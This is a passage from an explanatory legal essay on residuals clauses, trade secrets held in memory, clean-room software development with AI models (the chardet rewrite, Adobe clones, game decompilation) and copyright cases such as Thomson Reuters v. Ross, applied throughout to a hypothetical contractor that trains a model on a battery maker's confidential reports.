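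### What a typical clause allows

A typical residuals clause covers only information in intangible form, which excludes documents and files. Someone on the recipient's staff must hold the information in unaided memory, must have had authorised access to it, and must not have memorised it in order to reuse it. The clause grants no licence under the owner's patents or copyrights, so an engineer who remembers how a patented cell works still can't build one.

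*Residuals Clauses vs Feedback Licenses* (2025), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the example of a software company whose developers pick up undocumented techniques while working on a client's application. A residuals clause lets the company use those techniques in later projects.

"Unaided" rules out notes, saved emails and photographs of whiteboards. Terms.Law, a website of legal guides and contract templates, suggests asking whether the person would have to look something up to get it right. In its example, an engineer remembers that a clever way of caching data made a system ten times faster, but doesn't remember the algorithm itself. She may use the idea but may not look up the algorithm in the documents. By that standard the charging rule is a residual, but the recipe usually isn't, because few people remember exact quantities.

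Terms.Law also includes among residuals "negative secrets", such as the knowledge that a technique doesn't work. Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025) cites a $70 million verdict, upheld on appeal, as an example of liability for misusing negative secrets. The defendant, Neovasc, had signed a confidentiality agreement to help another company develop a heart valve. A residuals clause might let an engineer who remembers which 57 additives ruin a battery cell use that knowledge, when doing so could otherwise make the engineer liable.

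### Why recipients ask and owners resist

Recipients want the clause because their staff can't unlearn what they have read. Wyrick's *Nondisclosure Agreements*, another law firm's guide, points out that this knowledge blends with everything else a person knows. Without a clause, a large company that looks at a start-up's technology and later builds something similar risks a lawsuit over what its engineers remember. According to Terms.Law, these clauses became standard in Silicon Valley, partly because California voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. Start-ups that need an investor or a large partner often have to accept a residuals clause.

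Owners object that their most valuable information may be the easiest to remember. A template letter from Terms.Law argues that a person can memorize a formula but not a large dataset, and that nobody can tell whether someone remembered information or wrote it down and later destroyed the notes. Owners therefore ask to exclude some information, most often trade secrets, source code and customer data. Excluding trade secrets takes away much of what the recipient wanted, because the clause then covers only confidential information that doesn't qualify as a trade secret.

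There is very little case law. Terms.Law says that courts have generally upheld carefully drafted clauses, but it names no decision. Its suggestion that a court might ignore a clause expressly covering trade secrets is doubtful, because a signed clause looks like the owner's consent. Wyrick's warning that a broad clause could destroy an owner's trade-secret protection is more persuasive. A battery maker that let every recipient use the recipe from memory would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable precautions.

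### Memory is no defence without a clause

In most US states, the law still protects a trade secret that someone has memorized. In *Ed Nowogroski Ins., Inc. v. Rucker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Washington heard a case about three insurance salesmen who left for a rival agency and pursued their old employer's customers. One of them, Darwin Rieck, said he knew his top fifty clients by heart, so the trial judge awarded no damages for those clients. Rieck owed about $6,000, while a colleague who had behaved in much the same way owed about $73,000.

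The Supreme Court held that the form of the information doesn't matter and sent the case back for a new calculation. It quoted a treatise's criticism that the opposite rule places "a premium upon good memory and a penalty upon forgetfulness". It also cited an Illinois case in which it made no difference whether someone had traced blueprints, had a photographic memory, or had learned them through constant exposure. A developer's ten passes through the same reports are close to constant exposure.

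In *Al Minor & Assoc., Inc. v. Martin* (2008), the Ohio Supreme Court applied the same rule to Robert Martin, a pension analyst who had signed no employment contract and taken no documents. He used only his memory to win 15 of his former employer's roughly 500 clients, and had to pay $25,973. The court observed that Ohio's statute protects "information" and doesn't mention writing. Orrick's *Making Memories* (2019) reports that an Oregon appeals court agreed in 2019, though courts in Georgia and Louisiana have protected only written lists.

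Confidentiality contracts can also restrict what people remember. Microsoft's standard licence for technical documentation has no residuals clause, and its definition of confidential information covers information in "tangible or intangible form". A developer must therefore keep confidential what she remembers as well as what she copied. The licence exempts information that was public, that she already knew, that she got legitimately from another source, or that she developed independently.

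*Can't Get It Out of My Head* (Murphy, 2023) argues that courts have neglected the remembering person's state of mind. The US statutes require the defendant to know, or have reason to know, that the information came with a duty of secrecy. Someone who honestly mistakes a remembered idea for her own may not meet that requirement. Murphy's approach would help the engineer much more than the contractor, which knows which reports it used for training.

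If remembering a recipe is no defence for a person, storing it in a model's weights is unlikely to be one for a company. The contractor therefore needs a contract clause that expressly covers its model.

### The skill an employee may keep

An employer doesn't own everything its staff learn. The Washington court accepted that former employees may use their general knowledge, skills and experience to compete. In England, the best-known case on this point is the Chancery Division's *Faccenda Chicken Ltd v Fowler* (1984). Barry Fowler managed a fleet of refrigerated vans that sold fresh chicken to butchers and supermarkets. He left to start a rival business, and several van salesmen joined him. They knew the customers' addresses, usual orders and prices, and their contracts did not restrict their use of this information. Faccenda sued them for using it and lost.

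Under the judge's scheme in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, employees may use trivial or public information at any time. They may also use confidential information that inevitably stays in their heads and becomes part of their skill, but only after they leave the job. Specific trade secrets still belong to the employer, even if the employee had to learn them by heart.

The Court of Appeal upheld the result in 1985. According to *Nature of Confidentiality in Information*, a summary of the appeal, the court told judges to consider how easily the disputed information could be separated from what the employee was free to use. The court also said that an employee who deliberately memorizes a customer list for later use breaches the duty of good faith. Residuals clauses similarly exclude information that was deliberately memorized.

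Under this approach, an engineer could probably take the charging rule to a new job, because it is hard to separate from her general understanding of batteries. The recipe would stay with the battery maker because it is easy to isolate. Other cases are less clear, and the court in *Lancashire Fires Ltd v S A Lyons and Co Ltd* (1996) said that the line between skill and secret can be "very hard to draw".

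### Testing a model against the clause

A model meets some conditions of a residuals clause only if one reads them loosely. Its weights are a file on a disk, and Terms.Law's guide treats any written or electronic record as an aid to memory. The weights work much like such a record if the model can recite the recipe, but "record" is a less natural description if it can only give good advice about charging.

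The clause is about what the recipient's staff remember unaided. An engineer who asks a model for the additive is consulting something, just as she would be if she opened her old notes. That holds even when the model has no documents in its prompt, though its own recall is then unaided in one sense.

In practice, the condition about authorised access limits residuals to what particular people had time to read. At 2,000 words a report and 250 words a minute, an engineer would need about 2,700 hours, or 67 working weeks, to read the whole collection once, and she would then forget most of it. A training program can process it several times in far less time. The student model never had access to the reports, so it fits this condition even less well than its teacher.

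The ban on deliberate memorization is the hardest condition for the contractor to meet. Terms.Law's sample wording excludes anything a person memorized "for the purpose of retaining and subsequently using or disclosing it". The contractor trained its model to retain what was useful in the reports for later use. It could reply that it wanted general patterns, not the text. That would be more believable if it had removed duplicates, trained on the data only once, and tested whether the model recited the text.

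There is still a reasonable case for letting a model keep general patterns. Suppose the engineer who remembers the charging rule writes a hundred training examples from memory and fine-tunes a model on them. A clause that lets her employer use her memory for any purpose probably allows this. It seems odd to forbid a second model that gives the same advice just because it learned the rule directly from the reports. The owners can also check a model more easily than an engineer's memory, because an examiner can prompt the model thousands of times.

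The case against applying residuals clauses to models is mainly about scale. An engineer forgets, works a limited number of hours, and takes her memory with her when she leaves. The contractor can run a thousand copies of its model, sell the weights and keep them indefinitely. Some models can also recite most of a novel, which very few people can do. Accepting the risk of what five engineers might remember therefore doesn't commit a battery maker to accepting the risk of a file that retains far more.

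The usual justification for the clause is also weaker for models. People can't read the reports without learning from them, so a company that wants its engineers' judgment on them can't avoid residuals. But it can have a model use the reports without training on them, by putting them in the prompt. Murphy quotes a New York court that said in 1911 it could not make a man who changed employers "wipe clean the slate of his memory", but a court can order a company to delete a model. Models also don't have careers, and protecting careers is much of the reason for letting employees keep their skills.

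A court should therefore read an ordinary residuals clause as covering people only. The parties can agree to let a model keep general patterns, but they would have to write that into the contract and define "general." The battery maker would also have trouble wording its claim if it sued over everything the model had learned. Jones Day describes a 2019 case in which a court found a claim over "positive and negative learnings" too vague.

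### What recent contracts say about learning

Many older nondisclosure agreements don't mention models. Terms.Law's *AI In NDAs* (2025) compares several kinds of agreement. The classic kind may let staff use what they remember, but it doesn't specify whether the recipient may train a model. The strictest kind forbids training and bans model residuals, even if it lets staff use what they remember.

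A ban can also be too broad to work. Carta's *AI clauses in NDAs* quotes a clause against putting confidential information into any AI model, "whether for training, fine-tuning, inference" or other purposes. Inference means running a model, and Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace now have AI features, so a recipient could breach the clause by using ordinary office software. Carta reports a move towards clauses that restrict only training and fine-tuning.

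Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) advises parties to deal separately with pre-training, fine-tuning, weights, derived data and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. It also suggests agreeing on whether data may enter an AI agent's long-term memory. An agent might take notes on the battery reports and consult those notes months later. The notes are neither human memory nor weights, so a contract that mentions only those two would not cover them.

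A sample clause in Law Insider's *No AI/ML Training Sample Clauses*, written for unreleased software, goes further than most. The licensee may not use the software's data or outputs to "directly or indirectly create, train, test, or otherwise improve" an AI system, including its weights. Under similar wording, the contractor would breach by training the teacher, and very probably by training the student on the teacher's answers. The word "test" would also bar the contractor from using the reports to choose the best of 16 finished models. This is a source test, so the battery maker would not have to recover anything from the weights to prove a breach. Terms.Law's *Technology Clause* cautions that courts have not yet interpreted such clauses extensively.

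Companies that sell AI services often want the opposite arrangement. In *Shadow Derivatives*, Mark McCabe, a lawyer who spent twenty years negotiating technology contracts at companies including IBM and Accenture, argues that their contracts turn learning into a kind of property. The contracts define the customer's output as only the text or images it receives, reserve every right they don't expressly grant, and assign improvements to the vendor regardless of whose data produced them. Together with the usual ban on training competing systems, these terms leave nobody else with a right to what the model learned, so the vendor never has to claim ownership of it.

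In McCabe's example, a bank licenses a fraud-detection system, and the vendor fine-tunes it on the bank's transactions and corrections, making it much more accurate. The contract gives the vendor all "derivatives and improvements", including trained models and general learning. When the contract ends, the vendor sells the improved system to the bank's competitors. The vendor has in effect given itself a residuals clause for its model, while denying the bank one by banning it from training competing systems.

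McCabe would have courts ask whether the customer could see and value what it was giving up. Mayer Brown's *2026 Trends for Technology Transactions* (2026) supports the premise that customers may not be able to, noting that many don't know how a vendor trains its AI or what data the system accesses. McCabe also notes that US appeals courts disagree about contracts restricting material that copyright leaves free to use. The Seventh Circuit enforced one in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* because it bound only its parties, while the Fifth Circuit took the opposite view in *Vault v. Quaid*.

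McCabe's claim that even large customers almost never negotiate over learning is harder to accept for 2026. Mayer Brown lists training restrictions and intellectual property ownership among the key terms to negotiate. *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from the contract-software company ThoughtRiver, calls data and training restrictions the most commercially sensitive area, with buyers wanting absolute control and suppliers often resisting blanket bans. McCabe's argument is more convincing for small customers that have to accept standard terms.

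A vendor can also own a model without having the right to use everything in it. Vinti and Choy (2026), in *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk*, warn that a model trained on one customer's inputs may recreate those inputs for another customer. If the bank's contract gave the vendor the trained weights but required it to keep the transactions confidential, the vendor could own weights that it was not allowed to offer to anyone else.

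The battery maker and the contractor could avoid some of this by agreeing that the contractor will train only an adapter. Everything the teacher learned from the reports would then be in the adapter, which the battery maker could own and take back with the reports. The contractor would keep its original model, and also the student unless the contract covered models trained on the teacher's answers.

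## What does clean-room development prove, and can an AI model take part in it?

A company may have to show that it built its product independently if it has no contract that lets it keep what it learned. Software companies have done this since the 1980s by using a clean room, a way of working that keeps the people who build a product from seeing the original. This is harder when the builder is an AI model that may have been trained on the original.

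### Two teams and a specification

The law firm Reed Smith describes the usual procedure. A first team, sometimes called the dirty team, studies the original program and writes a specification of what it does, but not how its code does it. A second team, the clean team, which has never seen that code, writes a new program from the specification alone. In a careful project, before the clean team sees the specification, a reviewer removes anything in it that copyright protects, such as copied code or comments. Both teams keep dated records so that the company can later show a court what each person saw.

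The best-known examples are clones of IBM's BIOS, the built-in program that starts a computer and lets other software use the keyboard, screen and disks. Rivals needed a compatible BIOS to run software written for IBM's machines, but copying IBM's code would have infringed its copyright. Slashdot's *AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* credits Columbia Data Products with the technique in 1982. *Can coding agents relicense open source* (Willison, 2026) says Compaq used two teams in the same way. A specification might require that a program calling the keyboard routine with the value 0 gets back the next key pressed. The clean team has to produce that result but writes its own code to do it.

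A copyright owner has to prove copying, usually by showing that the defendant had access to the original and that the two products are similar. Someone who independently writes the same thing has not copied it. A clean room is good evidence that the builders had no access to the original, but no law requires one, and a company can defend itself with other evidence.

### Clean rooms in court

Clean-room code can also serve as a control experiment. In the 1980s Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the instructions inside a processor that carry out each command. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), NEC replied that similar code was to be expected because the hardware left programmers little choice. An engineer with no access to either company's microcode then received the hardware and wrote his own. Tech Monitor reported that NEC called the result very similar to Intel's, while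 Intel saw significant differences. Intel also pointed to errors that appeared in both companies' code and to how quickly NEC had written its version.

The judge ruled in 1989 that copyright protects microcode but that Intel had not proved infringement. SmarterMSP, a trade blog, reports that the court treated the clean-room microcode as "persuasive evidence" for NEC. The engineer's work showed what a person without access to Intel's microcode would write, though not how NEC's own staff had written their version. Training a model without the battery reports similarly shows which answers don't depend on them.

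In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, Altai did a clean rewrite of a program that contained copied code. A programmer named Arney had left Computer Associates for Altai and kept a printout of a program called ADAPTER. About 30 percent of the first version of Altai's program OSCAR came from ADAPTER, according to Digital Law Online. When Computer Associates sued in 1988, Altai locked the ADAPTER code away and excluded Arney from the rewrite. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Computer Associates International Inc v Altai Inc*, eight programmers who had not worked on the old version replaced the copied parts, using a description of what the program had to do.

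The trial judge found that Altai's rewritten version was not substantially similar to ADAPTER, and the appeals court agreed after setting aside the elements that copyright doesn't protect. The clean room therefore protected Altai from copyright liability for the new version, but Altai still had to pay $364,444 for the copied one. The trade-secret claim remained unresolved. The trial judge had held that copyright law displaced that claim, but the appeals court sent the question back to him.

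### When the specification contains the secret

A specification that copies no protected expression may still contain a trade secret. Suppose the contractor's dirty team reads the battery maker's recipe and writes that the cell should contain 2 percent of a particular additive. A reviewer looking for copied expression would leave that sentence in, because the quantity is a fact. The clean team could then build the battery without seeing any reports, but the contractor would still have used the secret.

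Reed Smith warns that a clean room is no defence if the company acquired a secret improperly. The reviewer removes the author's expression but keeps what the product does, so the review could let through the battery maker's secret, which is about what makes the battery work. Removing the recipe too might leave the clean team with nothing useful. The dirty team can avoid this problem by getting its information lawfully, for example by taking apart a battery it bought in a shop.

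### The chardet rewrite

In March 2026, a dispute over chardet, a small free-software Python library, tested whether Claude could do the clean team's job. Chardet guesses which encoding a text file uses. The byte 233 means é in one common Western European encoding and й in a common Russian one, so software that guesses wrong displays nonsense.

Mark Pilgrim wrote the first version of chardet in 2006 by translating Mozilla's code into Python. He released it under the LGPL, a "copyleft" licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms. Dan Blanchard has published every release since 2012. The LGPL kept chardet out of the standard library that comes with Python, and in 2021 Blanchard wrote that he had no real way to change the licence (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

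On 2 March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0, a complete rewrite made with Claude in about five days, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. He had written a design document, started from an empty repository, and told Claude not to base anything on code licensed under the LGPL or GPL. He then reviewed and tested every part of the result. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) lists the new version as 41 times faster and 2.3 percentage points more accurate than version 6.0.0.

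Pilgrim objected two days later. He argued that a "complete rewrite" made no difference because the maintainers had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code", and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights. Blanchard agreed that he had not kept the traditional separation, but he called a clean room "a means to an end". He said the goal was to produce code that is not a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an earlier one. As evidence, he cited results from JPlag, a source-code plagiarism detector, which found at most 1.29 percent similarity with the previous release. Older releases had scored about 80 to 93 percent.

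A low score doesn't prove independence. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into the programming language Lisp would also score low, but most people would still call it derived. This objection is weaker against the actual rewrite, because a translation keeps the original's design, while version 7.0.0 replaced it with a more accurate 12-step sequence. Some ideas did carry over from version 6.0.0, released under the LGPL eight days earlier: both versions use statistics on pairs of characters and sort encodings into historical eras. Copyright doesn't protect ideas like these, but a source test would count them.

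The Build, a blog about database software, sides with Pilgrim and argues that Blanchard needed permission from everyone who held copyright in the old code. He needed it only if the new version still contains some of their protected work. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version to use the LGPL, because nobody had identified any such material in it. Open-source lawyer Heather Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, judges that Fontana is probably right about copyright.

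Blanchard kept the rewrite and published four more releases in March. With the last, on 24 March, he changed the licence of every 7.x version to 0BSD, which does not require users to credit the author. Meeker sees this as an attempt to avoid the question of whether anyone can own copyright in AI-written code. Later that spring, The Build noted that no court had ruled on whether a model trained on the original can be a clean builder.

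Much of the anger was about the name. Corbet thinks the same code released as "detectchar" would have caused much less trouble. The name doesn't affect whether Blanchard copied, but it does matter to a substitution test. Version 7.0.0 would fail that test because he designed it as a direct replacement for the old library.

### What Blanchard knew, what Claude read and what Claude had learned

Pilgrim complained that Blanchard knew the old code. Other critics said the code could also have reached the new version through the files Claude read while working or the data Anthropic had trained it on.

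Blanchard's knowledge of the original would have been no problem if he had only written the specification, since the dirty team is supposed to know the original. But he also reviewed Claude's code and asked for changes. Each correction could have moved the program closer to a solution he remembered, even unintentionally. Meeker suggests that an AI can help by serving as an intermediary between the person who writes the specification and the person who builds the product, but Blanchard filled both roles.

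It is easiest to check what Claude read, because Blanchard published his working documents. Willison found in them that Claude had consulted one file from the old code, a list of character sets and their properties. Such a list is mostly factual, so it probably contributed little that copyright protects. But Claude's use of the file weakens Blanchard's statement that he started with no access to the old source code, and in a strict clean room he would have had to explain it.

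Claude's training is the hardest to assess. Willison thinks Claude very likely trained on chardet, but he can't confirm it. If it did, telling Claude to avoid LGPL code could not remove that knowledge from its weights. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, when asked about its abilities, said it can't always tell whether its code resembles code from its training. A model's account of itself is weak evidence, but this one fits how training works, because the weights keep no record of where each pattern came from.

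Chardet, like *Harry Potter* and unlike the battery recipe, has many copies online, so Claude may have memorized parts of it. The JPlag score suggests that Claude did not recite long stretches of the old code, but it can't show how much Claude's training on chardet helped with the new version.

Following NEC's experiment, someone could test this by giving Blanchard's design document to a model that had never trained on chardet and comparing its program with Claude's. Features that both programs shared with the old code would probably come from the document or the task itself, while features that only Claude's shared with it would more likely come from Claude's training. The second model would have to program about as well as Claude, or the differences would mean little.

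### What cheap rewriting has changed

Clean rooms used to be so expensive that most companies accepted the original software's licence instead. Reed Smith describes a traditional clean room as requiring two teams, lawyers, and months or years of engineering, whereas the chardet rewrite took one developer less than a week. MALUS, a satirical website that takes real payments, sells AI rewrites of open-source software. Mondaq's *Can AI legally clone open source* raises the same doubt about MALUS that critics raised about Claude, which is that the model writing the new code may have been trained on the old code.

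Commercial software came next, when the developer Brandon Thomas released free replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, in October 2026. He had built them with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released only on 22 September. Thomas calls his programs clean-room versions, and the Photoshop replacement uses Adobe's published description of Photoshop's file format. Guadamuz cautions that it is unclear whether the process would stand up to scrutiny or how much of the code Claude wrote. The programs are early and incomplete, but Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* (2026) reports that Thomas's company has since added a word processor, a spreadsheet and presentation software.

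AI has also made it much easier to rebuild the source code of video games, but this is usually the opposite of clean-room development. Decompilation reconstructs source code from a finished program, so the builder studies the original throughout. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that most of the recent game projects use "matching" decompilation, in which the new source code must compile into exactly the same bytes as the original. An AI agent can automatically check each attempt for a match and keep trying for hours, but an exact match would badly weaken any claim of independent creation.

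Such projects used to take volunteers years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that decomp.dev, a website where the volunteers shared tools and tracked progress, announced on 15 October that it was closing because AI had broken the community. Many of the models' recent successes built on five or six years of human work.

Automatically checking rebuilt code against the original makes a large difference to the result. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using AI agents to rebuild a commercial shooting game. After a month, the agents had covered about 80 percent of it, and the game started and loaded maps. The code was easy to read but often wrong, because the agents had invented some of the logic and left out other parts. Heumann's team then decided it needed an automatic comparison with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI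 agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that 83 percent of its functions now match the original byte for byte.

People have come to use the term "clean room" more loosely as rewriting software has become easier. Walled Culture applies it to REA, a tool that lets an agent investigate a feature in someone else's app and build its own version without the source code. But REA can examine the compiled program, which contains the same instructions in another form. If one agent both reads those instructions and writes the replacement, the dirty and clean teams are not separate.

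Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Apple's computers, has responded to what it describes as AI-disguised copying by moving all of its code from the MIT licence to the GPL. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) quotes the project's complaint that others had published its unfinished work after using AI to disguise the source. The GPL gives Asahi a stronger claim against a disguised copy, but it would do little against a rewrite like chardet's if courts accept that rewrite as independent.

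### Using a model as the clean team

A model could serve as the clean team if its training data excluded the original. This is hard to ensure for public code because copies turn up in unexpected places. Training only on permissively licensed code would not have excluded chardet, because Python's package installer, pip, has an MIT licence but included a copy of chardet for years. The developer would have to search the training data, including that of any teacher models, for full and partial copies, or use a model trained before the original existed.

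Confidential data is easier in this respect. If the battery reports have never leaked, an ordinary public model has not trained on them and could be a clean builder, but the contractor's teacher and its student could not.

The company would also need a complete log of what the model received, including prompts, files, search results, test results and messages from other models. An agent with internet access could download the original, so it would need to work offline or with a fixed set of approved sources. Test results can also reveal the secret recipe. Suppose an automatic test shows only whether a proposed battery recipe matches the secret one. With 12 possible additives and 50 possible quantities, an agent could find the right combination in at most 600 attempts without seeing the report. The company should therefore base its tests on public requirements or on a battery it bought lawfully.

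Finally, someone other than the specification's author would have to filter it before the model received it. Another model could help, but Heumann's reviewing agent accepted the explanations in other agents' comments instead of checking the original. A reviewer should therefore compare the specification directly with the original, without seeing the author's justifications. Once the model starts building, anyone who knows the original should communicate with it only through the reviewer.

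The contractor's distillation resembles a clean room, with the teacher as the dirty team, its 100,000 answers as the specification and the student as the clean team, except that nobody filtered the answers. A reviewer could have deleted any that contained the recipe, but might not have recognized traits hidden in ordinary words or numbers. Starting the student from an unrelated public model would reduce the risk of passing on those traits. The charging rule would still reach the student, because a reviewer who removed only protected expression would have no reason to delete good advice about charging.

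## When does copyright law treat a derived work or a model as a copy?

Courts ask how much of the author's own expression a translation, a film adaptation or now an AI model contains, much as they did with Altai's rewritten program. A company can therefore infringe copyright by copying a few paragraphs, but not by using only another's most valuable idea.

### Ideas, expression and derivative works

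A competitor that reads the battery maker's reports may write a guide recommending slow charging, but it may not copy the reports' paragraphs on the subject. Changing a few words doesn't help, because US courts look for substantial similarity, even if the works aren't identical, though they test for it in different ways. Lemley and Cooper explain that the federal appeals court for California compares objective features of the two works and then asks how an ordinary person would respond to them. The federal appeals court in New York once asked whether a songwriter had taken "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners". No fixed percentage of a work has to be copied, and a single passage can be enough.

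The similarity required for infringement depends on the kind of work, and Haviv and colleagues describe a spectrum from thin to thick protection. A novel gets thick protection because a novelist makes free choices in nearly every line. A test report consists mostly of facts in a standard order, so its protection is thin, and a competitor would probably have to copy it almost word for word to infringe.

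Copyright owners also control derivative works, such as translations, dramatizations and abridgments. A Polish translation of *Harry Potter* shares few words with the original but still needs permission, because the scenes, characters and dialogue carry over. However, US courts treat something as a derivative work only if it is substantially similar to the protected expression in the original.

Copyright law doesn't count a contribution that leaves none of the source's expression in the result, so a battery designed with the help of the reports is not a derivative work of them, however much time they saved. Trade-secret law is broader here because it counts any substantial contribution from the secret.

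### Abstract, filter, compare

The appeals court in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) set out a three-step method for comparing programs. Suppose the battery maker sells a charger that runs a 1,000-line program, and a rival sells a charger that runs a similar one.

The court would first describe the original program at several levels of abstraction. The most abstract level is its purpose, to charge a cell without overheating it. The next is a rule that halves the current when the cell passes 45 degrees, followed by the division of the program into parts, and finally the code itself.

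The second step filters out what copyright doesn't protect at each level. The purpose and the halving rule are ideas. The sensor's manufacturer dictates the format of the temperature readings. There may be only one efficient way to write some of the calculations, and one routine may come from a public textbook. Suppose that leaves 300 lines, including 40 warning messages that an employee wrote in comic verse.

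In the third step, the court compares only those 300 lines with the rival's program and considers how important any copied part is to the original. If the rival took 30 of those lines, it has probably infringed, even though they are a small part of the original program. If it took only the halving rule and the sensor format, it has not infringed, even if it learned both by reading the battery maker's code.

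A plagiarism detector that compares whole programs skips the second step. It would count the sensor format as a similarity, and the verses might barely affect its overall score. In the Altai case, the judges gave no weight to the resemblance between the two programs' organization charts, because the charts were simple and obvious.

When a court applies the filter to the test reports, little remains except the wording. A student model that gives excellent advice about charging in different words therefore contains nothing that a court would compare with the reports. But the contractor copied all 20,000 reports, including their wording, into its training files, and a developer can be liable for that kind of copying even if none of the wording reaches a customer.

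### From headnotes to a search engine

The start-up Ross Intelligence lost a copyright case against Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, calls it the first AI-training copyright case that a US appeals court has decided. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Each headnote links to the passage it summarizes. The opinions are public, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes.

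Ross wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from about ten million public opinions. To train it, Ross hired a company called LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos with the help of a subcontractor. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers took many of the questions from headnotes.

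In a hypothetical headnote, a landlord who accepts late rent for six months loses the right to evict the tenant for lateness. The memo would contain the headnote rewritten as a question, and its "great" answer would usually be the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross then trained its program on the memos. The finished product showed lawyers only what judges had written, not the headnotes or memos.

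The copying that made Ross liable was in the memos. Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely matched a memo question but differed significantly from the opinion. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared all three texts and found 2,243 headnotes that no reasonable juror could deny the writer had copied. He included the opinion in the comparison because a writer whose question matched it equally well might have taken the words from there.

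On appeal, Ross did not contest that LegalEase had copied headnotes or that Ross was responsible for the copying, so the court had to decide only whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use of them was fair. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court did not decide whether the trained program was a copy of anything, and Thomson Reuters did not have to extract a headnote from the program.

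### Why competition mattered

Fair use is a US defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. Ross argued that its purpose was different because Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, while Ross used them only to train a program.

The court accepted that training was "arguably" a slight difference, but both companies ultimately used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. Brinsa quotes the court's conclusion that the use was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions but used the headnotes because that was quicker. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." This distinguished Ross from the software companies in earlier cases, which had to copy a rival's code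 to make their own programs work with it.

The two courts disagreed about whether the amount taken favoured Ross. FKKS's *Court rules that developers use of copyrighted material to train AI*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 ruling, explains that Bibas had decided it did because no headnotes reached the public. The appeals court counted the amount against Ross because it had taken more than it needed. Ross had pointed out that it used only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the appeals court treated each headnote as a complete work. That percentage amounts to about 22,000 headnotes, ten times as many as the judgment covers.

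Ross's competition with Westlaw mattered in assessing both the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. Ross advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched. The ruling therefore combines a source test with a substitution test. Ross would have passed a content test that looked only at what its product could show users.

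The ruling may not have covered the most useful thing Ross took, which was Westlaw's links between legal points and passages. A search engine has to learn which passage answers which question, and Westlaw's editors had already matched millions of legal points to passages. If LegalEase had written its own questions from the opinions but still used those links to find the "great" answers, Ross's program might have worked about as well. Thomson Reuters could then have argued that its selection of links was original, but it could not have relied on 2,243 nearly identical sentences.

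### The Authors Alliance's objection

The Authors Alliance, a non-profit that supports wide access to authors' work, filed a brief for Ross. After the ruling, its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticized the court for getting the merger doctrine wrong and doing "a disservice to fair use". Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect an expression if there are only a few ways to express the underlying fact or idea (Mondaq, *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor*).

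Headnotes are an obvious candidate for merger. A headnote has to state a rule accurately, usually within 800 characters, and under Westlaw's guidelines, editors should generally follow the court's language. There may be only a few good ways to say that accepting late rent for six months waives the right to evict. If Thomson Reuters owned them all, it would come close to controlling how the rule can be stated.

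The court replied that the editors had real choices, such as which points to cover and which facts to include. Thomson Reuters could also answer that the 2,243 selected headnotes all differed significantly from the opinions they summarized, so the judge's wording was at least one other way to express each point. That doesn't fully meet the objection, since two or three ways may still be too few, and a judge's page-long explanation of a rule doesn't show that anyone could summarize it differently in a sentence. Merger looks like a good defence for the shortest headnotes but a poor one for those in which the editor had to select and condense several facts.

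Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing* quotes the group's warning, made before the appeals court ruled, that the trial judge's reasoning on fair use "could inhibit countless legitimate activities". Many uses of copyrighted text, such as search indexes and plagiarism detectors, involve copies that no customer sees. The appeals court did not condemn such copies in general. It distinguished the case from Google Books, which copied whole libraries to build a search tool whose purpose differed from that of the books.

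Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan (2026) sees implications for generative AI in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The court stressed that Ross's program generated no text, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect others to test the court's reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately. The appeals court, which sits in Philadelphia, does not bind federal judges in California, two of whom found in 2025 that training language models on books was fair use. One of them emphasized that the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, the kind of evidence Thomson Reuters had.

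If the battery maker sells access to its reports, and the contractor's model answers the same customers' questions, the contractor is in much the same position as Ross. If the battery maker only makes batteries, the model doesn't replace anything in the market for the reports, and fair use is a more promising defence. The contractor would still face claims for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets.

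### Is a model a derivative work?

In several early US lawsuits, authors and artists argued that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. If courts had accepted this, the plaintiffs would not have needed to show that any particular work could be recovered from the model. Judges dismissed the claim in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a suit by artists over an image generator, and in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over Meta's language models.

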